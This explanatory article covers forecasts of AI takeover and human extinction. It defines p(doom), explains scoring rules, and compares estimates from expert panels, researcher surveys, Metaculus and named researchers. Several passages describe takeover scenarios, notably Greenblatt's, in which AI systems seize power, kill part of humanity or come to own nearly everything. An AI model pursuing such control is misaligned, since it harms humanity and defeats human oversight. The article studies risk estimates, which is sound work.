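# Forecasts of AI takeover and mass death, and how far they can be measured

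## What does it mean to forecast an AI catastrophe?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or take control of its future. They come from AI researchers, forecasting panels, online platforms and, more recently, language models, and they cover different outcomes. An *AI catastrophe* here means an event, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. An *AI takeover* means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not many people die. *Disempowerment* means a severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Extinction is a narrower outcome than AI catastrophe, because an AI-caused disaster that killed 90% of people within a year would be a catastrophe but would leave hundreds of millions alive.

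One such estimate appeared in a post on X that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote the post on 8 September 2026 to announce that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

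Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), then publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the sharpest human minds. The figure was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and he called the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported.

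The post still caused alarm. Some readers thought it was a communications blunder, and others thought it was marketing a few weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed part of the shock to people inside and outside AI labs understanding "10%" differently. People in a lab can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

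### What the number asserts

Several outlets changed Hubinger's forecast when they reported it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the quoted post. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the deadline from "the next decade" to "this decade", although the article itself gave the correct deadline. The Canadian newspaper L'Express later attributed the 10% figure to Coxon.

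Each of these small slips changes the forecast. "This decade" leaves about four years, where Hubinger allowed ten. The condition matters just as much. If proper safeguards are as likely as not and would remove the danger entirely, a 10% chance of extinction *without* them is a 5% chance overall. Even the original wording is loose, since 11% and 95% are both "more than 10%". Read literally, a chance that AI *could* kill everyone is also a claim about what AI will be able to do, though Hubinger presumably meant the chance that it happens.

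Numbers of this kind are informally called *p(doom)*, short for "probability of doom". The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong by Tim Tyler, a programmer, who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He argued that people had been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, perhaps because doom attracts attention. The term stayed mostly within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when it became small talk in San Francisco. Strangers at two technology events that year casually asked the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose for his figure, according to Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score*.

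In casual conversation, people use "doom" to mean different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that the term can hide different deadlines and conditions. It could refer to AI killing everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He reports that one podcaster uses it for the chance that AI *ever* kills everyone, a claim that could not be disproved however long people survived.

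A reader's comment under King's essay shows how two people can misunderstand each other when they define p(doom) differently. Alice says that hers is 90%, meaning disempowerment, and Bob says that his is 5%, meaning death. Alice concludes that Bob is the optimist, but he puts the chance of disempowerment at 95%, higher than Alice does, and accepts it as a consequence of building AI.

### Belief and frequency

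Even when the event and the deadline are clear, the percentage itself needs interpreting. In one sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of similar cases in which something happens. HuffPost Greece's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* contrasts p(doom) with risks that people can calculate. The rules of the British National Lottery give a ticket about a 1 in 4.9 chance, or 20.4%, of winning some prize. For road crashes, the risk comes from a count of deaths, more than a million a year among about 8 billion people. This gives a crude annual risk of roughly 0.01% per person, though that average is a poor guide to any one driver's risk.

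In the other sense, a probability is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is given what they know. For example, someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow should think 70 pence a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it does.

Only degree of belief applies directly to a one-off event. The ten years after September 2026 will happen once, so nobody can count how often they end in extinction. The past doesn't help much either, because humanity has never gone extinct, as the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* observes. Frequencies of other events, such as wars, pandemics and the extinction of other species, may still inform the belief, but somebody has to judge which of them are relevant, and that judgement is also a belief.

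*We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, argues that putting a percentage on an existential threat is legitimate so long as everyone understands it as subjective confidence. The essay separates risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to build one. It places existential threats under uncertainty, so reading the percentage like lottery odds creates an illusion of precision. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is harsher. It argues that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would rightly ask to see the evidence. These positions are compatible because a person can honestly report a bad belief, so we need some way to tell good beliefs from bad ones.

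### What makes a forecast checkable

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert pundits were often too vague to be held to account. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) summarises Tetlock's remedy as tying the forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Forecasters call the deadline the *horizon*, and the event must happen by then to count. *Resolution* means declaring the question answered, using criteria fixed beforehand. For example, "It will rain tomorrow" can be resolved if it is restated as "The gauge at the airport will collect at least one millimetre between midnight and midnight", because somebody can read the gauge the next day.

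Forecasters usually start with a *base rate*, the frequency of the event among comparable cases. If it rained on 12 of the last 30 days, the base rate for rain tomorrow is 40%. Those 30 days are the *reference class*, and a different class (say, tomorrow's date in each of the last 30 years) may well give a different rate. The forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about tomorrow, such as an approaching weather front.

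A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event on the assumption that something else happens. Say that the front has a 75% chance of arriving, that rain is 90% likely if it does and that rain is 10% likely if it does not. The overall chance of rain is then

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70.

Splitting p(doom) this way can show where people disagree. Two researchers might both put the chance of extinction at 20% if AGI arrives within the decade, and at practically nothing if it does not. If one thinks AGI is 90% likely to arrive in that time and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their overall figures are 18% and 2%, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI would be. The date of arrival is their *crux*, the question whose answer would change the view of one or both of them. However, a conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition never comes about.

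Surveys usually report the median or mean answer, and the choice matters a great deal when probabilities are small. If five forecasters say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median (the middle answer) is 5%, but the mean (the sum divided by five) is 20% because the 82% answer pulls it up. A 2023 survey of AI researchers found a similar gap, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years.

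### Keeping score

If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that alone doesn't show she was wrong, because a 70% forecast allows for dry days. Testing her requires many forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If she is well calibrated, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave 70%. Frequencies can therefore be used to check beliefs, even when no single forecast describes a frequency.

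Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasters for assigning higher probabilities of rain to the days when it rains than to the days when it doesn't. Under the two common rules, lower scores are better.

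The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A 70% forecast of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on a wet day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on a dry one. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 ≈ 1.20 if it stays dry, because a 70% chance of rain implies a 30% chance of no rain.

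Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. Take somebody who really believes 70% and wonders whether to exaggerate or to hedge:

| Stated chance of rain | Brier: wet / dry | Brier: expected | Logarithmic: wet / dry | Logarithmic: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 / 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 / 1.20 | 0.61 |
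| 90% | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 / 2.30 | 0.76 |

The expected score weights the wet result by 0.7 and the dry one by 0.3. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes b and states q has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b) + (q − b)², and the second term is zero only when q equals b. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The worst possible Brier score is 1, whereas a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic score, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

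Tetlock and his colleagues used Brier scores to find unusually good forecasters. From 2011 to 2015 their Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about elections, wars, treaties and markets, most of which resolved within about a year. The project called roughly the top 2% in each season *superforecasters*. They were generalists, not subject specialists, and as a group they kept much of their lead in later seasons, which luck alone would not explain. Their record covers short-run questions with known answers, and nobody yet has a comparable record on questions about 2050 or 2100.

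### Where AI catastrophe strains the method

Tetlock's remedy requires waiting to see whether a forecast comes true. Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans. If that prediction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Many of the questions also run for decades, so the forecasters will have retired or died before anyone can score their answers. Some questions may never be resolved, because people could disagree about whether humanity had lost control of its future.

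The second difficulty is that no AI takeover or AI catastrophe has ever happened. A weather forecaster can check a base rate against thousands of days, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has to choose which other events to treat as comparable, and the starting probability depends on that choice.

Finally, forecasters who give different small probabilities get almost the same score if the event does not happen. If humanity is still here in September 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will have a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it a 1% chance will have a score of 0.0001. Both are close to 0, the perfect score.

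## How likely do forecasters say it is?

Published estimates run from a fraction of 1% to 70%, partly because the people giving them are answering different questions. Most of the group estimates come from four sources: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer forecasting questions every month; a repeated survey of researchers who publish at AI conferences; a one-off survey of leaders in AI safety in February 2026; and Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can post forecasts on questions such as will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024).

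The survey and panel figures in this table are medians, with some means added. The Metaculus figures combine its users' forecasts.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming slow AI progress | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
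| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts, assuming rapid AI progress | AI catastrophe | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts / superforecasters / public | AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 10% (mean 18.3%) |
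| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| October 2025 | 142 Metaculus users | Humans are extinct, from any cause | Five years after AGI | 2% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus users | AI cuts the population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% |
| June 2026 | 468 Metaculus users | An AI failure is the cause | Applies only if a global catastrophe occurs | 25% |
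| June 2026 | 329 Metaculus users | The population falls by 95% or more | Applies only if AI causes a catastrophe | 30% |

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP began in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer its questions, and respondents explain their forecasts in writing. Tetlock is a co-author of the paper, as is Narayanan, whose essay with Kapoor called existential risk probabilities too unreliable to inform policy.

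In Wave 9 of the panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe as defined earlier, with AI as the direct cause. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports that the experts' medians for a catastrophe of that size from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the experts attribute roughly half of the total risk to AI.

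Forecasters in Wave 9 also gave conditional forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the change from slow to rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, but from only 0.08%.

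These answers help show where the panel disagrees with people like Hubinger, who gives human extinction a chance of more than 10% within a decade. The panel's experts may be less worried because they expect AI to improve more slowly. They do expect AGI to take a while. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in Wave 8, held in April and May 2026, the median expert put an 80% chance on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. The definition of AGI was demanding, because the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

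But slow timelines can't explain the whole gap. When asked to assume the rapid scenario, the median expert still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%. That is half of Hubinger's minimum, even though it covers a period more than twice as long and an event that could leave most people alive. The panel and Hubinger must also disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be, or about how well people would respond to it.

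The written explanations offer some support for the second possibility. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A low forecast of AI catastrophe can therefore depend partly on a fairly hopeful forecast about governments. In the same wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

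Respondents also disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each expert's estimate of total catastrophic risk, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress but about 30% under slow progress. Experts with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. Two forecasters could both expect terrorists to start a pandemic after asking a chatbot for advice, but only one might count it as an AI catastrophe.

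The published highlights of Wave 9 give no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe. It may well differ from the experts' median, because the two groups' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten in a 2022 tournament (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The superforecasters' figures are available for the much smaller disaster in the table, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave it a 70% chance, experts 62% and the public 35%. If such an event happens by 2050, both the experts and the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives very roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into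 critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

In the same weeks, the same experts put the chance of AI doing serious harm by 2050 at 62% when the threshold was 50 deaths and at 2% when it was more than 800 million. A headline saying only that experts expect "an AI disaster" could refer to either forecast.

Some of Wave 9's forecasts will be much easier to check. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next wave, which was about possible benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth, so Wave 9 still has the panel's latest forecasts of catastrophe.

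### AI researchers

The largest set of answers comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to every author from six leading AI conferences and journals whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. About 15% took part (2,778 people). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

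The survey's general question on existential risk asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk. The other respondents received one of two similar questions at random, one of which had a 100-year limit. The median for each of the three questions was either 5% or 10%.

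About 85% of the invited researchers did not reply, and those who were frightened of AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the group paid respondents and sent reminders to draw in people with no special interest in AI's dangers. The group also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%.

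Many of the answers came from people who said they had discussed the subject a few times at most, so it is hard to attribute the 5% to people who were already strongly worried about AI. AI Impacts says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and treats them as rough estimates. It argues that they are worth collecting because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey showed this to be false.

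The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On the general question the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey recruits from.

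The median had thus doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but AI researchers had not necessarily become twice as worried. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Portfolio reports that, across all three versions combined, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or higher, so the median only just reached 10%. If a few in every hundred had said 5% instead, the median would have been lower, quite possibly 5% again. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median a long way.

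In the 2024 round, a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, according to the quartiles reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which seems fair for this question.

Researchers' expectations about timing have moved more clearly. In the survey's 2016 round, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when asked in 2024 when every occupation could be automated, they answered 2098. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the two answers are 56 years apart. Anyone basing a forecast of catastrophe on these dates has to choose between them.

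### Safety leaders and Metaculus

People who work on the danger give much higher numbers. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine gave 70% or more.

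These respondents had mostly chosen their careers because they thought the risk was serious, so their median is weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The question also didn't mention AI, so a respondent who expected a nuclear war to wipe out humanity would have counted it, though AI was plainly on most people's minds. Some answers depended heavily on the word "disempowerment." One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around.

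The attendees also expected AGI much sooner than LEAP's experts did. The median attendee thought there was an even chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timing accounts for only part of the disagreement about risk, as with LEAP.

Metaculus users gave estimates closer to LEAP's. In October 2025 they gave a 2% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI arrives, and a 2% chance that AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Both estimates predate the AI incidents that alarmed many researchers in summer 2026.

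The forecasts on Metaculus's "Ragnarök" questions are more recent but harder to use. As of 20 June 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, an AI failure would be the cause. They gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. Multiplying the two suggests that about 7.5% of global catastrophes would be near-extinctions caused by AI. Neither forecast covers how likely a global catastrophe is, so it would be a mistake to quote the 25% as "Metaculus's p(doom)".

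Metaculus users, at 25%, appear to attribute a smaller share of the total risk to AI than the experts in LEAP, whose medians gave it about half. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" could exclude a catastrophe in which the AI worked as a terrorist intended.

Later surveys have not produced a better estimate. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% thought it somewhat plausible. These answers don't give the probability of a catastrophe, because "plausible" is not a number and a "major risk" can exist without causing harm. According to Kauk,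 the median answer from 241 language models to AI Impacts' general question was 10% in November 2026.

### Named individuals

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. Hubinger's 10% was widely reported that week, and Hinton may have been endorsing a number he had been given, so the two figures can't be treated as independent estimates. Axios also reports that Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10–20%, and that Elon Musk puts it as high as 20%, but gives no deadline for either figure.

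Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That outcome is vaguer than extinction, and he gave no date for it. But the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines its own questions carefully, later described his estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

Some people who have worked in the leading labs give higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Both spoke in video interviews for the non-profit Palisade Research, described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that its interviewees are not a representative sample. It found them through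 its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving's statement had no time horizon. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Nobody can work out his overall figure without knowing how likely he thinks that condition is.

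Other forecasters don't give percentages. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano also said that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Axios quotes him adding that most people could then die, so he treats mass death as a possible consequence of an AI takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if labs build superhuman AI with present methods, then "everyone dies". This amounts to a forecast close to 100%, conditional on labs building superhuman AI that way, which they may never do.

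Doubters are better represented in the surveys. A quarter of researchers gave 1% or less in the 2024 round, and at least one in twenty of those who answered the general question in 2023 gave 0% or a figure that rounds to it. The scoring rules in section 1 imply that a literal 0% is a very strong claim, and a person who means it should be willing to bet everything they own to win a penny.

### Converting to yearly rates

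Some of the differences between these estimates come simply from the length of time they cover. Suppose that the chance of the event is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − h)ⁿ, so the probability P that it happens at some point in those years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, which gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

For LEAP's 2% by 2050, there were about 24.5 years between the survey and the end of 2050. The yearly rate is 1 − 0.98^(1/24.5), or about 0.08%. For a 10% chance within a decade it is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1%. The other estimates with a clear deadline convert in the same way:

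| Estimate | Stated probability | Years | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 4.5 | 0.07% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 24.5 | 0.08% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 74.5 | 0.07% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress | 5% | 24.5 | 0.21% |
| AI researchers in 2023, extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 100 | 0.05% |
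| Safety leaders, extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 74 | 0.39% |
| Hubinger, extinction within a decade | More than 10% | 10 | More than 1% |
| Williams, extinction within three years, if no regulation or slowdown | 70% | 3 | 33% |

LEAP's three headline figures imply nearly the same annual risk, 0.07% or 0.08%, whether the period ends in 2030, 2050 or 2100. This is a little strange, because one would expect the danger to grow once AI overtakes people, and the panel's median date for AGI is 2050. The rate may be flat because the panel combines people who fear the next few years with people who fear the second half of the century. Respondents may also have just chosen a somewhat bigger number for each later date.

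Even after the conversion, Hubinger's minimum is about 13 times the expert panel's yearly rate up to 2050, and he was talking about everyone dying.

A yearly rate is only an average. A 10% chance over ten years could mean about 1% every year, or no danger for five years and then about 2% a year for the next five. The rate also may not hold after the forecast's deadline. Extending Hubinger's minimum rate to 2100 would put the chance of extinction above half, which he did not claim. He might think that humanity will either lose control of superintelligence early or learn to manage it.

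Several estimates can't be converted. Irving's and Amodei's have no deadline, and neither does AI Impacts' general question. The Metaculus question about extinction after AGI covers a period whose start date is unknown. Even the researchers' 100-year figure may be less precise than it looks, because their 2023 median was 5% with or without the deadline.

Similar rates can also refer to different outcomes. The AI researchers' 0.05% is close to LEAP's 0.07%, but only the researchers' survey would count a permanent AI takeover in which nobody died, and only LEAP's would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity but left the survivors in charge. The word "catastrophic" is ambiguous too. In a study of 272 experts by MIT researchers and others, it could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic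 risks from AI* (2026).

The AI researchers' and safety leaders' forecasts are the most comparable, because both cover extinction or permanent disempowerment over much of the same period. The safety leaders' yearly rate is nearly eight times as high. They answered more than two years later, and their question allowed for causes other than AI, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap that large. The choice of respondents is the most likely main reason.

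## How much does the number depend on who is asked and how?

Whoever runs a survey chooses whom to ask, which outcome to ask about, what form the answers take and how to combine them. Each choice can change the result severalfold. In one experiment, changing the form of the answer made the result nearly a million times smaller.

### Choosing the outcome

Four outcomes are common in these forecasts, and they overlap less than their names suggest. LEAP's question is about an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years), while AI Impacts' question is about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Stricter questions, such as the one on Metaculus, require the human population to fall below 5,000.

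The Forecasting Research Institute used the fourth definition, "existential catastrophe", in a project that brought together 22 people who were either worried or sceptical about AI. Jhrosenberg, a member of the project's team, said in an online discussion that the term covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years starting before 2100, either global GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level) or the population stayed below 1 million.

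The same event can count under one definition and not under another:

| What happens | More than 10% dead in five years | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | The institute's existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus kills a fifth of humanity, and society recovers | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI systems seize power, kill half of humanity and keep the rest alive in a growing economy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
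| AI systems gain permanent control without killing anyone | No | Probably | No | No |
| An AI attack leaves half a million survivors, and their numbers never recover | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the institute's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought AI systems in control would probably make the economy grow much faster, not collapse, and he expected them to keep some humans alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which is still enough to live well. In another, AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. Humanity loses control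 of its future in both scenarios, but neither meets the definition.

Jhrosenberg replied that the institute had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After several interviews with experts, the team still had no satisfactory way to decide whether that potential had been destroyed. Its worried advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. His definition would also have had to exclude AI systems that people had deliberately chosen as successors and would not regret choosing, which he admitted made it unfortunately complex.

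The worried participants can't have shared Greenblatt's view. Their median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and if that covered only a quarter of the danger, the full danger would be 100%. But the definition did affect how far apart the two sides looked. The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe was 0.1%, so the worried group's was 250 times as high. When the institute asked about more than 60% of humans dying within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the worried group's was only 32 times as high.

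The gap between the worried group and the sceptics narrowed when the institute widened the outcome and extended the deadline. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes a question about whether, within the next 1,000 years, AI would either cause human extinction or at least halve the population and greatly reduce human wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

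Forecasts of disasters from any cause show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in its 2022 tournament, experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%. For the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction and about twice theirs for the 10% death toll.

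In an April 2023 post, Paul Christiano gave separate estimates for AI takeover and mass death. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 of those 20 percentage points, so he expected about half of takeovers to kill most people. Somebody could accurately report his p(doom) as 11%, 20% or 22%, depending on which outcome they meant.

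The survey asked AI researchers about extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so their answers can't be separated into the two. AI Impacts says some evidence suggests that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the combined figure. Some respondents wrote that they had other risks in mind, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those risks.

### Percentages and odds

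The largest effect of an answer format comes from a survey of the public that the institute ran alongside its tournament. College graduates estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

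One explanation is that people use the numbers that each format brings to mind. A reader commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that people usually see percentages in situations such as elections, where the chances lie between 5% and 95%, and see odds in lotteries. To that reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate of the chance of extinction and 1 in 1,000 felt like a high one, though they are the same number.

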